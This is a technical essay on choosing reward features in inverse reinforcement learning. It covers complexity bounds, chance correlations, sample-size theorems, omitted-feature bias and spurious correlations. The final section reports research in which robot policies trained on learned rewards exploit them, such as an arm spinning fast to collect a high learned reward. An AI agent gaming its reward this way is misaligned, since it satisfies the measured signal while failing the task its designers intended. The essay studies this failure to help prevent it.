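With four data points, a class containing one function has a complexity of 0, because there is no other function to choose in response to the flips. A class containing the constants +1 and −1 has a complexity of 0.375, because we can choose the constant that matches the more frequent result. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 has a complexity of 1.

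Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, use this measure to choose between sets of reward features. They start from a standard theorem about losses between 0 and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

average loss on new data ≤ average loss on the sample + 2R̂ + 3B√(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

A good fit to the sample is weaker evidence when the class of reward functions can easily fit coin flips. Qu and colleagues show that for a linear reward, the class's complexity, which measures how easily it fits coin flips, is at most the limit on each weight, times the sum of the features' largest values, divided by √N, where N is the number of demonstrations. If every weight and feature is at most 1, then 150 demonstrations give a bound of about 1 for 12 features and 93 for 1,139. Part of this increase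 occurs because a reward with more terms can take larger values.

The increase is much smaller if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, because the best way to fit the coin flips is then to put all the weight on the one feature that happens to match them best. For K features, the complexity is at most √(2 ln K/N), which is 0.18 for 12 features and 0.31 for 1,139. Qu and colleagues impose this constraint to fix the scale of the reward, but keep the looser bound. An L1 penalty limits the total weight, so it protects against noise even if the list of features stays long.

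### Lucky features

The filter has a different weakness, because it uses the demonstrations to decide which features to keep. Suppose none of the K = 1,139 candidates is related to the labels. With N = 150 trajectories, their correlations with the labels will typically be around 0.08 in size, and those with correlations larger than 0.16 will pass a test at the 5% level. On average, 57 features will pass. The largest correlation will be about √(2 ln K/N), or roughly 0.3.

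The average of 57 holds even if the candidates are correlated with one another. The largest correlation would probably be lower in practice, because 1,139 products of the same 17 variables are not 1,139 independent attempts.

A filter that keeps 12 features will keep the 12 that happen to correlate best with the labels, with correlations of about 0.21 and above. If the candidates are independent, a regression on these 12 will explain about 40% of the variation in the labels, whereas 12 noise features chosen without looking at the labels would explain about 8%. Neither set would explain any of the variation in new data.

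Irrelevant features that correlate by chance can keep real ones out of the top 12. A feature with a true correlation of 0.2 will have a measured correlation of roughly 0.2 ± 0.08, so it will miss the top 12 about half the time. One with a true correlation of 0.4 will almost always be selected. The filter is therefore much better at finding a few strong features than several weak ones.

In their follow-up paper, Baimukashev and colleagues argue for selecting features because matching all of them can pick up correlations that "do not exist in the original data distribution", which is a fair description of chance correlation. But the selection step is also exposed to chance correlation when it chooses features from the same demonstrations.

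There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose 12 features from 1,139, and the natural logarithm of that number, ln C(1139,12), is about 64. A guarantee that holds for whichever set fits the data best must generally include this logarithm as an extra term.

Fitting k weights raises the log-probability of the whole sample by about k/2 through luck alone, which is 6 for 12 features and 570 for all 1,139. Choosing the 12 features from the data can add up to about 64 more, for a total of 70. By this rough measure, choosing 12 features from the data overfits about an eighth as much as using all 1,139, but about twelve times as much as using 12 features known in advance.

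### Guarding against luck

The simplest remedy is to hold some data back, for example by selecting features using 100 demonstrations and testing the selected features on the other 50. Of 1,139 noise features, about 57 would pass the first test at the 5% level and only about 3 would pass both. But selecting with 100 demonstrations instead of 150 raises the largest chance correlation from about 0.31 to 0.38.

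Cross-validation makes better use of the data by dividing it into, say, five parts and using each part once as the test set. Baimukashev and colleagues list it among their precautions against overfitting. For it to work, the features have to be selected again in every round, without the test part. If someone selects the features using all 150 demonstrations and cross-validates only the weights, every test part has already influenced the selection, so noise features will appear to predict the test data.

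Another option is stability selection, which repeats the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps only the features chosen nearly every time. Suppose each run selects 12 of 1,139 candidates and a feature must appear in at least 90% of runs to be kept. A standard bound then limits the expected number of noise features kept to 12²/(0.8 × 1,139), or about 0.16. The bound assumes that all noise features are equally likely to be selected and that the selection method does better than guessing.

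These remedies take little computation with a filter, but with an L1 penalty each repetition means running IRL again. It takes less computation to set the penalty β close to the largest error that chance is likely to produce. That error is again about √(2 ln K/N) if the feature totals have a standard deviation of 1. For 1,139 features and 150 demonstrations, β would be about 0.31, which would remove nearly all the noise features, but also any real preference that shifts the expert's average by less than 0.31.

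None of this helps if the labels measure the wrong thing. The filter would select the resting pendulum's angle on every random half of the data, because the physics is the same in each half.

### How many demonstrations are enough?

Two well-known theorems give a number of demonstrations that is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the learner's return is at most ε below the expert's. Both assume that the true reward is linear in k known features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

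Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to have

N ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses the reward weights that make it look worst compared with the expert. Their condition is

N ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

where ε′ is at most a third of ε, and smaller if the features or the computed policies are imperfect.

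The rewards are at most 1, so ε(1−γ) is the permitted loss as a share of the largest possible return. With a permitted loss of 10%, a failure probability of 5% and no other errors, the theorems give these numbers of demonstrations:

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 12, known in advance | 14,800 | 11,100 |
| All 1,139 | 2,440,000 | 19,300 |
| 12, chosen from 1,139 using the same demonstrations | 25,700 | 19,300 |

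Going from 1,139 features to 12 known ones reduces the requirement by a factor of 165 under the first theorem, but only 1.7 under the second.

The difference comes from one step in the proof. Abbeel and Ng first make sure that none of the k averages has a large error, which requires a number of demonstrations that grows only with the logarithm of k. They then convert the largest error into a distance between two vectors, which can be √k times as large, so they need k times as many demonstrations to compensate. But if the absolute weights sum to at most 1, errors in the averages can't change the return by more than the largest single error, so the conversion is unnecessary. Syed and Schapire, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, say they believe their sample-size analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The factor of 165 therefore probably comes from the proof and is weak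 evidence of how the algorithm behaves.

The last row of the table accounts for selection. If the 12 features are chosen using the data, any of the 1,139 could be among them, so all 1,139 averages must be accurate and the logarithm must cover them all. This allowance is smaller than 64 because the 10²⁸ possible sets share the same 1,139 averages. Under the second theorem, the saving from selection then disappears.

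Syed and Schapire also assume that someone knows whether each feature is good or bad. If no one does, they also include each feature's negative, which roughly doubles k and raises their figures by about 6 to 12%.

Both theorems describe the worst case, and their guarantees are weak for realistic amounts of data. With 150 demonstrations, the second theorem limits the loss to 86% of the largest possible return for 12 features and 113% for 1,139 features, neither of which is useful.

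Algorithms can do far better than this in practice. On a grid of 64 regions, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations. When they told it which regions carried rewards, it needed even fewer. This supports the claim that irrelevant features slow down learning, but a selection method would have to work out the relevant regions from the demonstrations.

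Comparing these guarantees with others requires care because, as *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, earlier theorems, including these two, use different measures of performance. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learner performs neither much worse nor much better than the expert, so a learner that imitates a bad expert will also perform badly. Syed and Schapire guarantee only that the learner isn't much worse, so it may be better.

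*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds that depend on the covering number of the policy class, which is the smallest number of policies needed for every policy in the class to be close to at least one of them. If k reward weights determine each policy and ten values per weight are fine enough, 10ᵏ policies are enough to cover the class. The natural logarithm of this number is proportional to k, so it is about 28 for 12 features and 2,600 for 1,139. Allowing only policies that a reward with few features can produce would therefore tighten such a bound considerably, as long as the expert's policy is still among them.

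### A guarantee for an L1 method

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) proves a guarantee for a method that uses the L1 norm directly. The proof assumes that the expert's optimal policy is known and that the noise comes from estimating the transition probabilities. The reward is a list R of n numbers, one for each state.

For every state and every alternative action, the method calculates how taking the expert's action instead would change the expected discounted visits to each state. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives the advantage of the expert's action. The expert is optimal if no advantage is negative. Komanduru and Honorio require every estimated advantage to be at least 1, which rules out the all-zero reward. Among the rewards that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the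 smallest sum of absolute values, ‖R‖₁. This is a form of support vector machine, a method that looks for a boundary with all the data points on the correct side by a margin.

The proof shows how the L1 norm limits the effect of noise. Suppose that some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 gives every expert action a true advantage of at least b. Suppose also that each estimated change in visits is wrong by at most e, where e is smaller than b.

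1. Under that reward, the estimated advantages are at least b − e. Dividing the reward by b − e makes them at least 1, so it meets the method's requirement.
2. The method chooses the smallest reward that meets the requirement, so its solution has ‖R‖₁ ≤ 1/(b − e).
3. Errors of size e can change an advantage by at most e‖R‖₁. The true advantages are therefore at least 1 − e/(b − e), which is zero or more whenever e ≤ b/2.

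The proof relies on the rewards being small in total, which limits how much they can amplify the errors. It does not use the number of rewards that are exactly zero.

For n states and k actions, the method needs on the order of n² log(nk)/b² samples. In the published version, Komanduru and Honorio replace n² with d², where d is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. A small b can make the number of samples very large. In their experiments, b was about 0.0032, so even without the constants, the n² formula gives about 8 million samples for a problem with five states and five actions.

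They tested the method on 30 random problems of that size and 30 with seven states and seven actions. With slightly more samples than the theory suggests, it found a reward that made the expert's policy optimal in almost 100% of trials. The other methods did far worse, including the linear programme from Ng and Russell's original paper. That programme also has an L1 penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference.

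This method's penalty also acts on the rewards of individual states, so it favours rewards that are zero in most states, not rewards that use few features. Komanduru and Honorio leave the extension to continuous states with basis functions for future work.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) considers the related problem of finding every reward consistent with an expert's behaviour. The number of samples that known algorithms need grows at most with the square of the number of states, and without further assumptions no algorithm can be efficient when there are very many states. HalfCheetah has 10¹⁷ discretised states, and the square of that is 10³⁴. Describing the reward with 1,139 features avoids this problem for the reward itself, even before any features are selected.

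## How many features should be kept, and what if a needed one is missing?

A short list of features keeps noise out of the reward, but it can omit something the expert cares about. Statisticians split the error in the inferred reward into two parts. The estimation error is the gap between the inferred reward and the best reward the listed features could express. It comes from having a limited sample, so more demonstrations reduce it. The approximation error is the gap between that best reward and the expert's true one, and it remains however many demonstrations are collected, because the listed features cannot express what is missing.

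The pendulum task of Baimukashev and colleagues contains an example of approximation error. The true reward penalizes torque, which is an action, but as Qu and colleagues point out, the candidate features describe only the state, so no selection of them can include the torque term itself.

### Structural risk minimisation

Adding features usually increases the estimation error and reduces the approximation error. Qu and colleagues use structural risk minimisation to look for the best balance between the two. They score each class of reward functions by how badly its best member fits the demonstrations, plus a penalty for the complexity of the class, and pick the class with the lowest score.

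To measure the fit, they check whether small changes to the expert's policy would increase the reward. Suppose a driver keeps to 60 km/h. If a candidate reward counts only progress, driving slightly faster would score higher, so progress can't be all that the driver wants. If the candidate also penalizes danger, the gain in progress from driving slightly faster and the added penalty may cancel at 60 km/h.

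More generally, the policy gradient is the rate at which the expected return changes as each parameter of the policy changes. At an optimal policy it is zero. Qu and colleagues estimate it from each demonstration with a standard formula, REINFORCE:

g(τ) = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

The first factor is the change in parameters that would make the expert's action more likely, and the bracketed term is the discounted reward that followed the action. The empirical risk of a reward is the average of a loss on g(τ) over the M demonstrations. In the experiment, this loss is the length of g(τ). For a linear reward, finding the weights with the lowest risk is then a convex problem that needs no further reinforcement learning, although it requires knowing the general form of the expert's policy.

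This test can accept wrong rewards. A reward of zero everywhere gives a gradient of zero, and so does the true reward with all its signs reversed. Qu and colleagues exclude both by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which works if the correct sign of each feature is known. Averaging the lengths of the gradients causes another problem. If two demonstrations give gradients of +1 and −1, the average gradient is 0 but the average length is 1. So even the true reward has a positive risk, and a wrong reward that produces less noisy gradients could have a lower risk.

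The penalty builds on the Rademacher complexity bound from section 3, which grows with the sum of the features' largest values and shrinks as demonstrations are added. For a linear reward with q features, the penalty is

2L × Σₜ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ Gₜ × (Φ₁(k) + … + Φ_q(k)) / √M

where k runs from t to the last step. Φₚ(k) is the largest size of feature p at step k in any demonstration, and Gₜ is the largest length of ∇log π at step t. L limits how fast the loss can change, and is 1 when the loss is a length. (The constant 2L follows from the paper's general definition. Its formula for linear rewards has 1/(2L) instead, which makes the penalty four times smaller when L = 1, and the experiment refers to that formula.)

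Qu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen reward has an expected risk of at most

lowest value of (expected risk of a reward + twice the penalty of its class) + a term for bad luck

The lowest value is taken over every reward in every class, so the method does nearly as well as someone who knew the best compromise in advance. The term that accounts for an unlucky sample shrinks as 1/√M and grows with √ln(4(C+1)/δ), where C is the number of classes. For δ = 5%, comparing five classes instead of one increases this term by only 10%. The guarantee covers the policy-gradient risk, not the performance of a policy trained on the reward.

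### The experiment with five classes

Qu and colleagues tested the method on a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the reward is minus a weighted sum of products of state variables and products of action variables. They trained an expert for 60 episodes, recorded 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps, and compared five classes:

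1. The state and action variables themselves.
2. The same, plus products of two state variables.
3. The same, plus products of two action variables. This class contains the true reward.
4. The same, plus products of three state variables.
5. The same, plus products of three action variables.

Averaged over 50 repeats, the empirical risk fell until the third class and then hardly changed, while the penalty kept rising. Their sum was lowest for the third class. In individual repeats, the method usually chose the third class and occasionally the first or second.

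This is a much easier problem than choosing 12 features from 1,139. The classes are nested, each containing the one before, so the method only has to find a stopping point and doesn't have to work out which products of state variables matter. If every set of 12 features were its own class, the term for bad luck would be only about 3.7 times as large as for a single class, but the method would have to fit weights for about 10²⁸ classes.

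The best class also depends on the amount of data. In this invented example, the penalties for the five classes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1,000 trajectories, and the empirical risks stay the same throughout:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk | 10 | 7 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Total with 100 trajectories | **13.2** | 13.3 | 13.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
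| Total with 1,000 trajectories | 11 | 9 | **7** | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Total with 1,000,000 trajectories | 10.03 | 7.06 | 4.09 | 4.03 | **3.96** |

With 100 trajectories, the method selects the first class, which contains none of the features in the true reward. So a small selected class may only mean that there was too little data to justify a larger one. Qu and colleagues describe the same tendency as protection against overfitting.

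### How a missing feature distorts the others

Suppose the true reward is 2a + b, where the features a and b each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If a method drops b, the best weight for a is no longer 2. On average, each unit of a comes with 0.8 units of b, so the weight that minimises the squared error is

2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8

The shorter reward explains 96% of the variation in the true one, but 0.8 of its weight is due to b and is correct only while the two features remain correlated.

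Now suppose the correlation changes to −0.8 in a new environment. The best single weight there is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If the learner keeps using 2.8, its mean squared error is 2.92, while the variance of the true reward is only 1.8, so guessing the average reward every time would be more accurate. The full reward, 2a + b, is correct in both environments. Dropping b therefore makes the learned reward depend on correlations, which feature selection was supposed to prevent.

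If a is the only feature left, the wrong weight does not affect behaviour, since 2.8a and 1.2a rank all policies in the same order. It does matter when the agent has to trade a against another feature. Suppose the reward also includes an independent feature c with a weight of −2. The learner will accept up to 1.4 units of c for one unit of a, but in the new environment it should accept at most 0.6.

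Dropping the more important feature does more damage. If the true reward is a + 2b, dropping b makes the weight on a 2.6 in the first environment, but the best weight in the second is −0.6. An agent that pursues a in the second environment will tend to reduce the true reward.

This example uses regression, which requires observed reward values, and IRL never observes them. But maximum entropy IRL gives the same answer if the totals of a and b over all possible trajectories follow a Gaussian distribution with the variances and correlation above. Rewarding 2a + b then raises the expert's average of a to 2.8, and a learner without b needs a weight of 2.8 on a to match that average.

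Dropping b can still be right when data are scarce. If someone estimates both weights by regression from N observations of the reward, with noise of standard deviation 3, the standard error of b's weight is 5/√N. With fewer than about 25 observations, this is larger than the weight, and dropping b gives better predictions on average, even where the correlation has reversed. With more data, keeping b is better, because additional observations reduce the error from estimating its weight but not the error from leaving it out.

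### Learners that cannot see what the expert sees

Someone who selects features can still examine the ones they dropped, but sometimes the learner never had a feature it needed. A car's sensors, for example, do not register everything a human driver notices. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much harm such missing features can do.

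The teaching risk is the length of the part of the true weight vector that the learner's features cannot express, after the vector is scaled to length 1. If the learner sees only some of the features, this is the square root of the sum of the squared scaled weights on the missing ones. For the reward 2a + b, the teaching risk is 0.45 without b and 0.89 without a. If the learner matches the expert on every feature it sees, its return differs from the expert's by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature expectations.

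One of their examples has five cells in a row, with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell, and the learner can see only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The expert goes to the right-hand end and alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average reward of 0.75 per step. The mirror image of this policy goes to the left-hand end and averages −0.75. Both policies pass through the middle cell equally often, so the learner can match the expert perfectly on this feature and still adopt the worse policy.

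The learner would be safer with a worse expert. If the expert alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, it averages only 0.25, but the learner can do no worse than −0.25 while matching it. Better demonstrations therefore do not make up for missing features and can make the worst-case result worse.

Haug and colleagues propose that the expert should also teach features, starting with the one that reduces the teaching risk most. They tested this on grids with 100 true features, where the expert could choose from 70 randomly generated features to teach. Over 100 trials, their method did clearly better than adding features at random. It did almost as well as simulating the learner with every possible addition, and took far less time. Learners often performed well even when the teaching risk was fairly high, so the performance bound based on that risk is pessimistic.

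This approach requires someone who knows the true weights. A method that has only demonstrations cannot calculate its own teaching risk.

### Detecting that something is missing

A learner can, however, check whether any of its possible rewards explains the demonstrations well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this with a confidence parameter β. They fix the length of the weight vector θ at 1 and treat a trajectory's probability as proportional to exp(−β θ·φ(τ)), where the features φ are now costs. A high β means the person nearly always chose low-cost trajectories, and β = 0 means they chose at random. If β is low for every possible θ, the robot probably lacks a feature.

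In ordinary maximum entropy IRL, the length of the fitted weight vector plays the role of β, so unusually small weights across all features can be a sign that a needed feature is missing.

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had three features: efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop.

- When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights.
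- When they kept it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, confidence was low for all weights.
- When they did the same from a different starting position, some of their paths also avoided the laptop. The robot became confident, wrongly, that the laptop was what mattered.
- When they kept the cup near the table, single demonstrations were hard to interpret although the robot had the right feature. The mathematically best path drops straight to the table, while people lowered the cup gradually. All 12 demonstrations together gave the right answer.

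The third result is the omitted-feature example with real people. When a known feature explains 96% of the reward, the missing 4% looks like slight carelessness. Detection is therefore least reliable when the missing feature is strongly correlated with a known one, because the known feature then absorbs most of the missing feature's weight. Bobu and colleagues say that a more expressive set of rewards makes this confusion more likely. With a short feature list, failures at least tend to be easier to see.

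The check also helped in a second study, where 12 participants corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. With a fixed β, the robot sometimes mistook an attempt to keep the cup upright for a preference about the cup's distance from the table. Estimating β and giving less weight to pushes the robot could not explain well significantly reduced the error when the robot lacked the relevant feature (p = 0.001) and made no significant difference when it had the feature.

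### Wrong assumptions about the expert

A poor fit may come from a wrong model of how the expert acts rather than from a missing feature. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in that model are harmless. If the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, the only harmless error in the maximum causal entropy model is a wrong assumption about how random the expert's choices are.

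*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also measures the size of the errors, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 is the maximum. If the method assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor or slightly wrong transition probabilities, no guarantee tighter than 0.5 is possible, and rewards that far apart are almost unrelated.

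These are worst cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the rewards might remove some of them. In the example with two places, A and B, if "in B" is the only feature, the inferred weight equals the true weight times the true discount factor divided by the assumed one. Mistaking 0.9 for 0.8 makes the weight 12.5% too large, but the agent still prefers B. The misleading reward from section 1 is ruled out because this feature can't express its penalty for entering B.

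But Skalse and Abate emphasise that this works only if the true reward is among those allowed. Their 2022 paper applies the same reasoning to sparse rewards. The result is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the true reward is sparse with probability 1 − δ, the method always returns a sparse reward when one fits, and its model of the expert is good enough for sparse rewards. The guarantee does not cover the remaining cases, where the expert cares about something that a sparse reward leaves out.

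Learning the model of the expert from the same data does not solve the problem either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) recounts a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a method that looks for the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model always has degenerate solutions available.

### Setting the number in practice

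The usual way to choose the number of features is to fit rewards with different numbers of features and compare them on held-out demonstrations. A common rule picks the reward with the fewest features whose score is within one standard error of the best. But if the held-out demonstrations come from the same environment as the training ones, they contain the same correlations, and dropping b will barely change the score. Holding out whole environments or starting positions gives a harder test.

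Another option is to require a minimum improvement for each added feature. The Akaike information criterion, a standard rule in statistics, requires the log-probability of the whole sample to rise by more than 1. That is too lenient for a search through a long list, because the best of 1,139 irrelevant features will raise the log-probability by about ln 1,139, or 7, by chance. A feature should therefore have to raise it by more than that to be added.

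After fitting, the expert and the learner should also be compared on the dropped features. In the Gaussian version of the example, a learner that uses only feature a matches the expert's average of 2.8 on a, but its average on b is 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.24, while the expert's is 2.6. With 150 demonstrations, the typical error in an average is 0.08, so a difference of 0.36 is unlikely to be due to chance, and b should go back in. This check needs little extra computation because the simulated trajectories already exist.

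It becomes weaker as the correlation rises. At 0.95, the difference on b would be only about 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance with 150 demonstrations. More demonstrations of the same kind would eventually reveal the difference, but it is usually better to vary the conditions so that the two features are less correlated. In Bobu and colleagues' work, the starting position alone determined whether the robot detected that a feature was missing or wrongly attributed the person's input to the laptop with high confidence.

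## Does a small feature set remove spurious correlations?

In section 4, the robot wrongly inferred that the laptop mattered because it had no feature for what people were really avoiding. A method can make the same mistake even when it has the right feature, if a wrong feature always appears with it in the data. Whether a smaller set of features prevents this depends on where the correlation comes from.

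A chance correlation exists only in the sample and fades as demonstrations accumulate. Keeping fewer features makes such correlations less likely, as the noise calculation in section 3 showed. A persistent correlation is a real property of the training environment. If the ground around popular places is usually paved, being on paved ground will predict being near a goal as well in 15,000 demonstrations as in 150, and as well in any demonstrations held back for testing.

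Baimukashev and colleagues argue for small feature sets without distinguishing chance correlations from persistent ones. Their argument is reasonable for chance correlations, but if a spurious correlation persists throughout the demonstrations, nothing in them shows that it is spurious.

### Two features that always coincide

Suppose an expert walks across a park and cares only about reaching a goal. One candidate feature counts steps near the goal, and another counts steps on paved ground. The goal stands on a paved plaza and the rest of the route is grass, so the two counts are equal in every demonstration.

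Looking only at these counts, a method can determine the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. If the sum is 2, weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or even 5 and −3 give every demonstration the same reward. The result then depends on how the method breaks ties:

- An L2 penalty charges for the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 1 and 1 cost 2, while 2 and 0 cost 4, so the penalty splits the weight equally.
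- An L1 penalty charges 2 for every split without a negative weight, so it is indifferent among them. It does rule out 5 and −3, which cost 8.
- A limit of one feature leaves either 2 and 0 or 0 and 2. Both fit equally well, and the two features have identical F-statistics, so the choice may depend on which one comes first in the list.

Now the agent moves to a park where the goal is on a lawn and the only paved ground is a car park. It has to choose where to spend its time:

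| Learned reward | Per step at the goal | Per step in the car park | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight split equally | 1 | 1 | Has no preference |
| Goal only | 2 | 0 | Goes to the goal |
| Paving only | 0 | 2 | Goes to the car park |

If the agent with no preference picks each place half the time, it does as well on average as an agent given one of the two single-feature rewards at random. A single-feature reward gives the agent a definite preference that the demonstrations don't support.

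*CIVIL* (2025), on teaching robots from images, gives a similar example in which a robot learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to track the bowl, or to use the bowl to work out where the cup is. The paper notes that a linear model with correlated inputs has infinitely many solutions, though this is strictly true only if the correlation is perfect. Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way even when the true reward is available. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right, so agents can confuse getting the coin with running to the right.

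### What the expert could have done instead

Ordinary regression uses only the recorded data, while IRL also uses a simulator, which shows what else the demonstrator could have done. Comparing the demonstrations with these alternatives can separate two features even if they coincide in every demonstration.

Suppose the first park also has a paved car park, away from the goal. To keep the arithmetic short, let each trip end in one of three places, and let each feature be 1 or 0 for the whole trip:

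| Place | Near the goal | Paved | Expert's trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaza | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Car park | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The features still coincide in all ten demonstrations, and the expert averages 0.9 on both. But a maximum entropy learner with zero weights visits each place a third of the time, so it averages 0.33 on the goal and 0.67 on paving. The gradient is therefore 0.57 for the goal and 0.23 for paving.

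With an L1 penalty of β = 0.1, the weights settle at 2.08 for the goal and exactly zero for paving. The learner goes to the plaza 80% of the time and to each of the other places 10% of the time. Its average on paving is 0.9, the same as the expert's, although it has no reward for paving. Rewarding only paving would not work, because the learner would visit the car park as often as the plaza and could not average more than 0.5 on the goal.

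The L2 penalty no longer splits the weight equally either. Equal weights would require the expert and the learner to differ by the same amount on both features, which is impossible as long as the learner sometimes visits the car park.

### The curvature argument

The general version of this argument uses the curvature of the log-likelihood, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. If the curvature is zero in some direction, the weights can move that way without changing the fit.

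Recall that L(θ) = θ·μ̂ − log Z(θ). The first term is a straight line in θ, so all the curvature comes from log Z(θ), whose derivative with respect to θᵢ is the learner's average of φᵢ. Changing another weight θⱼ changes the probability of each trajectory in proportion to φⱼ(τ) − E_θ[φⱼ]. Differentiating again therefore gives

∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ = −(E_θ[φᵢφⱼ] − E_θ[φᵢ]E_θ[φⱼ]) = −Cov_θ(φᵢ, φⱼ)

The averages are over the learner's trajectories, so the curvature is minus the covariance of the features under the learner's trajectory distribution. The minus sign is there because L has a peak. The covariance of the features in the demonstrations doesn't appear in the formula.

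Moving weight from paving to the goal, with their sum fixed, changes a trajectory's reward in proportion to its goal feature minus its paving feature. The curvature in that direction is the variance of this difference. The difference is always 0 in the demonstrations, so a regression would be flat in that direction. For the learner, the difference is −1 in the car park and 0 elsewhere, so the variance is 2/9 at the start and 0.09 once the weights have settled. Because the variance is positive, a single split of the weight fits best.

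Without the car park, the features would coincide in every possible trip, so the variance would be zero and more demonstrations in that park would not help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) states this as a general rule for a wider class of problems. The learner needs fewer demonstrations in directions where the curvature is larger, and no number is enough where it is zero. The paper's comparison of curvature with feature covariance implies that they match, up to a constant, when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, some of the covariance comes from luck, which carries no information about the reward.

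The argument also depends on the model of the expert. If the expert avoided the car park only because it was locked, but the simulator leaves it open, the learner will attribute his avoidance to a preference.

### What a filter discards

The filter that Baimukashev and colleagues first proposed scores features using only expert trajectories, before IRL begins. In the example, the goal and paving features each have a column of nine 1s and one 0, so they get the same score.

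The larger feature set is safer here because the later IRL step can still separate the two features if the filter keeps both. If the filter keeps only paving, the learned policy will match the expert's paving average of 0.9 by going to the plaza 45% of the time and the car park 45% of the time.

The follow-up method also scores trajectories from a half-trained agent, which may restore some of this information. If that agent sometimes stays in the car park and gets low labels for it, paving will correlate less with the labels than the goal does. But this depends on where the half-trained agent goes, whereas IRL compares the expert with a learner that is optimizing the current reward.

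### Choosing where to watch the expert

When the features coincide in every possible trajectory, someone has to change the environment to tell them apart. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose from a fixed set of environments with different dynamics. This is practical when an object's mass or friction is easy to change and skilled demonstrators are expensive.

The method first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn, until its reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the choice of environment. It then calculates the curvature that each environment would provide and picks the one that would add the most in directions where the total so far is small. To separate the goal from paving, it could pick a park with the goal on a lawn.

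Villin and colleagues' method keeps all the features and gets the missing information from better-chosen demonstrations. They prove that the loss in the worst available environment shrinks roughly as 1/n after n rounds, regardless of how many environments there are. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward.

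### Rewards that pass their tests and still fail

A persistent correlation can break without any change to the environment, because training a policy on the learned reward leads the agent to states that the data did not cover. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using rewards learned from preferences between pairs of trajectories. They used neural networks to learn the rewards, so the results are indirect evidence about linear rewards in IRL.

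They generated the preferences from known true rewards for three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person, and scratching an itch. With 52,326 comparisons per task, the learned rewards did very well on new comparisons, but most of the policies trained on them failed:

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
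| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the bad policies higher scores than the good ones, so a failure of policy training would not explain this. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast, and the learned reward for this behaviour was 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. Fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave it a slight positive weight. The agent could then collect a large reward by spinning much faster than the arm did in any training trajectory.

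**Distractor features.** The reaching robot's reward network had 13 inputs, eight of which, including the joint speeds, played no part in the true reward. Removing all eight drastically improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. This is good evidence that irrelevant features can do harm, but Tien and colleagues could tell which inputs to remove because they had the formula for the true reward. Removing the inputs also slightly raised accuracy on new comparisons, so the data contained some sign of the problem, but across their experiments such accuracy was a poor guide to the policy's performance.

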